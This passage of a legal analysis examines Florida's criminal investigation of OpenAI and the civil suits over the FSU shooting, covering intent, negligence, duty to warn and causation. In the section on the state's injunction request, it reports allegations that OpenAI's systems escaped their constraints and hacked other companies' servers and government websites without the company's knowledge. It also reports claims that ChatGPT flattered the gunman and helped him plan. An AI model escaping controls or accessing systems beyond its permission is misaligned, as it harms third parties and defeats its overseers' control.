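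The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns of this even for a much weaker rule, which would only make companies disclose their reporting criteria. It argues that companies will take the rule as encouragement to hand over sensitive chats, and that the police could then read messages they would otherwise need a judge's approval to see. That is speculative for a disclosure rule but quite likely for a duty backed by fines. Such a duty would also make people warier of confiding violent thoughts.

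The most defensible duty to report would be narrow, applying only once a trained reviewer had concluded that a user posed a serious risk to others. It would protect companies that decide in good faith, whether or not they report. It should not depend on imminence as strictly as OpenAI's rule did in 2025. Such a duty would take the final decision away from executives with a commercial interest in it, without sending every flag to the police.

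### What Canada and the American states have done

The Canadian government introduced a weaker proposal, House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), on 10 June, four months after the shooting. Chatbot companies would have to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more* (2026). A new commission would enforce the rules.

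Companies would also have to publish a safety plan. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's guide, *Bill C-34 what's changing and how digital service operators can prepare*, the plan must describe any procedure for telling the police about a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often the company uses it. Because the plan must describe "any" procedure, a company without one would apparently only have to say so. The British Columbia government had asked for more, and in a statement printed in Fraser Valley News Network's *Reaction Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media* (2026), it complained that the bill lacks "a clear national reporting threshold" for credible threats of violence.

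The disclosure rule would still be useful because it would let outsiders compare companies' criteria and turn OpenAI's single quarterly figure into a regular series. Parliament had not passed the bill by 19 October, when the justice minister tabled a statement on its implications for constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

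Twelve US states, not including Florida, have passed laws on "companion chatbots", which hold continuing conversations with their users. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws' common themes are telling users that they are talking to a machine, protecting minors, responding to crises and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Reporting violent users to the police is not among them.

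## What the law requires a company to know

No law in force in April 2025 required OpenAI to report a violent user to the police, so the Florida cases rest on older, more general criminal and negligence law. To convict OpenAI as an accomplice to murder, prosecutors would have to show that somebody there intended the killings. A victim's family can win damages by showing that the company should have taken more care, which may include finding out what its users were doing. No employee seems to have read the accused's messages before the attack, so the outcome of each case could depend on whether it requires proof of intent.

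### Florida's law on principals

Under section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime is a principal, and a court can punish him as if he had committed it. He need not have been present, but somebody must at least have attempted the crime. The Florida Attorney General's Office summarised this rule when it announced the investigation and stressed that an aider is "just as responsible" as the perpetrator, but it did not mention what an aider has to intend.

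To convict someone as a principal to another person's crime, Florida's standard jury instructions require that the defendant had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". He must also have done or said something that was meant to encourage, assist or advise the perpetrator, and that had this effect. In *Staten v. State* (1988), the Florida Supreme Court explained that a getaway driver is a principal if he knows about a robbery in advance and waits to help the robbers escape. A taxi driver who gave the robbers the same help without suspecting anything would have committed no crime.

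Prosecutors have less to prove about cause. Advice can count as help even if the perpetrator could have found it elsewhere, so OpenAI's argument that the information was public would be a weak defence on this point. The state would not have to convict the accused shooter first either, though it would have to prove the murders in OpenAI's trial.

### Whose mind counts

Uthmeier's remark that ChatGPT would face murder charges "if ChatGPT were a person" does not address intent. Suppose a librarian had answered the gunman's questions that morning. If she had suspected nothing, she would have committed no crime. If she had guessed what he was planning and kept answering, a jury might infer that she wanted it to happen, but prosecutors would still have to prove that she did.

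Prosecutors can't charge ChatGPT itself, because Florida's statutory definition of a person includes corporations but not software. They would have to show that a human being, or OpenAI as a company, had the required intent.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in a civil case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). It had to decide what a trading firm knew when its program traded cryptocurrency at extremely favourable prices, and it looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software. That approach suited a program that followed fixed instructions, but it would help less with ChatGPT, because nobody at OpenAI wrote the answer about the student union or decided in advance what it would be.

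Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that Uthmeier is considering charges against the corporation. American courts generally treat an employee's intent as the company's if the employee was doing his job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. Some states also require the involvement of a senior manager. Under either rule, some person must have had the intent. The people who trained the model had never heard of the accused when they chose how it would handle questions about guns. OpenAI's executives knew that some users would misuse ChatGPT, but nothing public suggests that any of them wanted a shooting.

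Courts have sometimes added together what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, even if no single employee knew all of it. Intent is much harder to combine this way. If one employee had seen the accused's chats and another had written the rule on firearms, the company might have known what both of them knew, but neither employee would have intended for anyone to be killed.

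Joshi said in a statement carried by PBS, "OpenAI knew this would happen." She is probably right in one sense, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can be almost certain that a few will plan violence, just as a maker of kitchen knives can. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that such knowledge was not enough for a civil claim of aiding terrorism. The social media companies in that case knew that the Islamic State group used their services, but the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack. OpenAI's position is a little weaker, because ChatGPT composed its answers for the user while the platforms mostly carried other people's posts. But the difference between knowing about misuse in general and knowing about this attack is just as large.

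Prosecutors could instead consider manslaughter by culpable negligence, which does not require an intent to kill. In Florida this means consciously following a course of conduct that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or serious injury. This charge fits Uthmeier's promise to examine who "should have done what" better than murder does. The test is still demanding, and because another person deliberately shot the victims, prosecutors would struggle to prove that OpenAI caused the deaths. The most damaging evidence would be a record showing that staff had warned about ChatGPT helping people plan attacks and that managers had shelved a fix. The training materials that Florida subpoenaed might contain evidence of such a warning.

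### Joshi's list of missing safeguards

Joshi sued in federal court in Tallahassee on 10 May 2026. Orlando Weekly lists claims against OpenAI for negligence, gross negligence, defective design and wrongful death, and a battery claim against the accused. Agraz (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*, also lists failure to warn and negligent entrustment. None of the claims against OpenAI requires an intent to kill.

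Her *Complaint* asks for two main safeguards. ChatGPT should have withdrawn from conversations that, "either alone or cumulatively", encouraged an interest in harming people, and it should have alerted a human that the police might need to investigate. Joshi argues that the accused's chats, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was about to hurt others.

She also lists techniques that developers already knew about, some of which fit the case better than others. Filters that detect attempts to trick a chatbot would not have helped, because the accused asked his questions openly. Software that scans replies for violent language would probably have passed a neutral sentence about lunchtime. Software that looks for signs of distress or danger as a conversation goes on fits better, as does training a model to recognise a user's intent from more than his keywords,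 but both would still have needed to consider the whole morning's messages.

Joshi alleges that ChatGPT either "failed to connect the dots" or "was never properly designed to recognize the threat". She can plead both because she does not yet have OpenAI's records. If OpenAI had a system to detect such a pattern and it failed, the dispute would be about how well the company tested and ran it. Without such a system, the question would be whether a careful company would have built one by April 2025.

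Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person the supplier has reason to distrust. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corp.* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed such a claim against K-Mart for selling a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. A sales clerk can see that a customer is drunk, but in the FSU case the signs were in text that OpenAI's software processed and that, as far as anyone knows, no employee read. To win this claim, Joshi would have to persuade the court that OpenAI had reason to know what its software had received.

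Joshi's claim of defective design may be stronger. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous product, meaning liable even without proof of carelessness, so OpenAI's ignorance of the plan would matter less. The court would first have to accept that ChatGPT is a product and not a service or a collection of ideas. Joshi points out that OpenAI's website calls it a product, that the company markets it to the general public and that everyone gets the same software. Her last point is in some tension with her complaint that ChatGPT used its memory of the accused to flatter him.

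### The state's suit and the Gourley suit

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Florida was the first state to bring such a case and that the suit alleges negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and breaches of product liability law.

The state's *Complaint* is largely about advertising. The state argues that OpenAI promised a safe and reliable product and sold something else. Among missing safeguards, the complaint stresses parental oversight and honest warnings about ChatGPT's faults. The state relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, under which a court can order a company to stop misleading people without finding that anyone meant to deceive them. Civil penalties require a wilful violation, but a violation counts as wilful if the company "knew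 or should have known" that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

That standard is far easier to meet than conscious intent, but the two are easily confused. In the headline of Waagmeester (2026), *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, the state argues that OpenAI knew, while the article begins by reporting that it should have known. The difference hardly matters in the civil suit, but it matters a great deal for a murder charge, where even proof that OpenAI knew would not be enough.

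The act excludes claims for personal injury or death. The state can use it to challenge what OpenAI told the public, but would need its other claims to recover anything for the deaths at FSU. The state also wants Altman to pay personally, and alleges that he has chosen which ChatGPT features go into production. That would connect him to the product's design, but it does not show that he knew about the accused.

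OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court. The judge found that the consumer protection claims arise under state law even where they rely on a breach of federal law, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). The state had prepared for a dispute over jurisdiction by writing in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. The ruling decided only which court will hear the case.

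Reese Gourley, an FSU student from Pennsylvania who was shot in the attack, sued in federal court in August 2026. She is suing OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies for punitive damages and compensation for her injuries, according to Sutton (2026) in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

Knowledge matters again when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Gross negligence means a conscious disregard for other people's lives or safety. If the misconduct was an employee's, the plaintiff must also connect it to the company's own conduct, for example by showing that managers knowingly condoned it. The lack of a safeguard would therefore support ordinary damages at most if nobody had thought of it, but would be much more serious if staff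 had proposed it and managers had rejected it to save money.

Askins and Mall have brought similar suits in the Tallahassee federal court, and both name Altman as a defendant.

### What OpenAI says it could not have known

OpenAI asked a federal court in September 2026 to dismiss one of the victims' suits. According to Law360, it argued that it could not have known about the gunman's plan, and that the law did not oblige it to give a warning that might have stopped him.

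"Could not have known" may mean that no employee knew of the danger, which is probably true. It may also mean that no reasonable system could have detected it, which is a question of fact. At this stage a judge has to assume that Joshi's factual allegations are true, including that the danger was apparent from the messages. The argument that OpenAI could not have known will therefore be stronger later, once both sides have OpenAI's records.

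The argument about duty is better suited to a motion to dismiss, because Florida judges decide whether a duty exists as a matter of law. People generally have no duty to control another person or warn others about him unless they have a special relationship with him or the potential victim. California's *Tarasoff* ruling created such a duty for therapists, but in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) a Florida appeals court refused to follow it and held that a psychiatrist did not have to warn the man his patient later killed. It is hard to see why a software company would owe a victim a warning if a psychiatrist who had treated the killer did not. Florida's legislature has since passed reporting rules for therapists, but they do not cover chatbots.

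Joshi can answer this with *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk must take reasonable care to reduce it. The defendant need not foresee the particular accident. On this view, OpenAI took on a duty when it released ChatGPT to the public, and failed in that duty by designing it badly. The accused would then be like anyone else who foreseeably misuses a dangerous product, and OpenAI would not need to have known his name or his plan.

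A plaintiff could also base a claim on the scanning OpenAI was already doing. In *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003), the Florida Supreme Court held that a company that had taken on the job of maintaining street lights owed a duty of care to a boy killed by a truck on a dark road. OpenAI had likewise taken on the job of looking for dangerous users. But hardly anyone at FSU can have relied on OpenAI to watch for gunmen in the way people relied on the street lights. Like a narrow reporting duty, a ruling for the plaintiffs on this ground would also discourage companies from looking.

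Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a safety measure that a company took after an injury to prove negligence or a product defect. The plaintiff may use it to show that the measure was feasible, if the company disputes that. Joshi therefore normally cannot use the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 to prove fault. She may be able to use them to show feasibility if OpenAI tells a jury that no system could have connected the accused's messages.

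Joshi's rejection of the free-speech defence, which Law360 reported, is stronger for the review system than for ChatGPT's answers, because failing to show a conversation to an employee is not speech. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, made a similar distinction in May 2025 in a suit over a teenager's suicide. She let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech. Her decision does not bind the court in Tallahassee.

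In her complaint, Joshi also tries to rule out a defence under Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. She argues that ChatGPT talks to its users and does not merely store what others have written, and that OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating the answers. This seems right for the advice on news coverage, which ChatGPT wrote for the accused. OpenAI would have a somewhat better case where an answer closely repeated a published source.

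### Proving that a safeguard would have mattered

CyberScoop quotes Joshi's claim of a "direct causal connection" between OpenAI's failures and her husband's death. In a Florida negligence case, she has to show that the failure was more likely than not a cause of his death. Causation looks like the weakest part of her case, and how weak it is depends on which safeguard she says was missing.

If she argues that ChatGPT should have refused to explain the shotgun, she has to address her own account that it did not fire in the attack. She also alleges that ChatGPT explained the handgun, which did kill people. She would have to show that, without the explanation, the accused could not have used the handgun or would have done less harm with it. ChatGPT's answer about the student union matters only if he would otherwise have come at a quieter time.

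If true, her claim that months of supportive conversation emboldened him would explain the whole attack. It is also the hardest to prove, because it depends on what he would have done if that year's conversations had been different. A claim about human review avoids that difficulty, but a jury would have to believe that a reviewer would have read the messages, judged them correctly and reached the police within about two hours.

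OpenAI can also argue that the gunman's decision to shoot was an independent cause. In Florida, another person's crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the crime was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. The dispute therefore again depends on how specific OpenAI's foresight had to be. By 2025 it was foreseeable that someone would plan an attack with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's published rules already covered advice on violent acts. It is much less clear whether this shooting was a foreseeable result of these answers, and a jury would normally decide that question.

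### The request to halt new models

On 28 September 2026 Uthmeier asked the court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the case continues. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

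The request relies heavily on events unrelated to FSU. It cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints, hacked into other companies' servers and got into government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Uthmeier says the company has admitted that it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

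These claims help the state's civil case, since a company that does not know what its systems are doing may well need outside supervision. But they weaken the criminal case, because the less OpenAI knew and controlled, the harder it is to argue that it consciously intended a murder.

The proposed order is also a poor remedy for what happened at FSU. A ban on minors would not have affected the accused, who was 20. A halt to new models would leave people using the existing ones and could delay improvements in how ChatGPT responds to signs of violence. The part about outside guardrails is more promising, if it means an independent body would test how ChatGPT handles conversations like the accused's. A court would normally want to know what those guardrails are before ordering a company to adopt them.

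### Uthmeier's proposed criminal law

Three weeks before he asked for the injunction, Uthmeier said he would push for laws imposing criminal penalties on technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The proposal suggests that he sees a gap in current law, although he may think it is sufficient and want a clearer statute anyway. A new law could not be used in the FSU case, because the US Constitution forbids states to punish people under a criminal law passed after the act.

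The legislature's most important choice would be which state of mind to require. If the law required a company to intend the crime, it would add little to the existing rule on principals. If it required no particular state of mind, a company could be guilty whenever a murderer found one of its answers useful, even if no precaution would have caught him. Companies would probably respond by refusing to answer ordinary questions about guns, crowds and the news.

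A workable law would fall between these. It could punish a company that knew its product was helping people plan violence and consciously failed to act, or one that ignored a specific duty, such as having a trained person promptly review the most serious flags. A company could then tell in advance what it had to do. In the FSU case, prosecutors would have had to ask whether OpenAI had a working review system, which they could check in its records, rather than what ChatGPT would have deserved if it were human.

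### Where the cases stand

No court is known to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for the FSU shooting as of early December 2026.

| Case | Where | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigation of OpenAI | Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution | Still under way in September 2026; no charges reported |
| Joshi's suit | Federal court, Tallahassee | Joshi opposed the free-speech defence in October 2026 |
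| Askins's and Mall's suits | Federal court, Tallahassee | Both filed by July 2026 |
| Gourley's suit | Federal court | Filed in August 2026 |
| Florida's civil suit | State court, Highlands County | Injunction requested on 28 September 2026 |
| Murder case against the accused | State court, Tallahassee | Trial due to begin on 8 June 2027 |

Campbell told WTXL that the murder trial could last three weeks and involve hundreds of potential witnesses. It may produce evidence that both sides in the civil cases want, though it will not decide whether OpenAI is liable. Prosecutors may use the chat logs to prove premeditation by showing that the accused had made up his mind and was planning carefully. OpenAI could then argue that he would have attacked without ChatGPT's help. If the defence argues that he was ill and easily influenced, the victims' lawyers could cite the same evidence to show that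 months of conversation with a chatbot made a difference.
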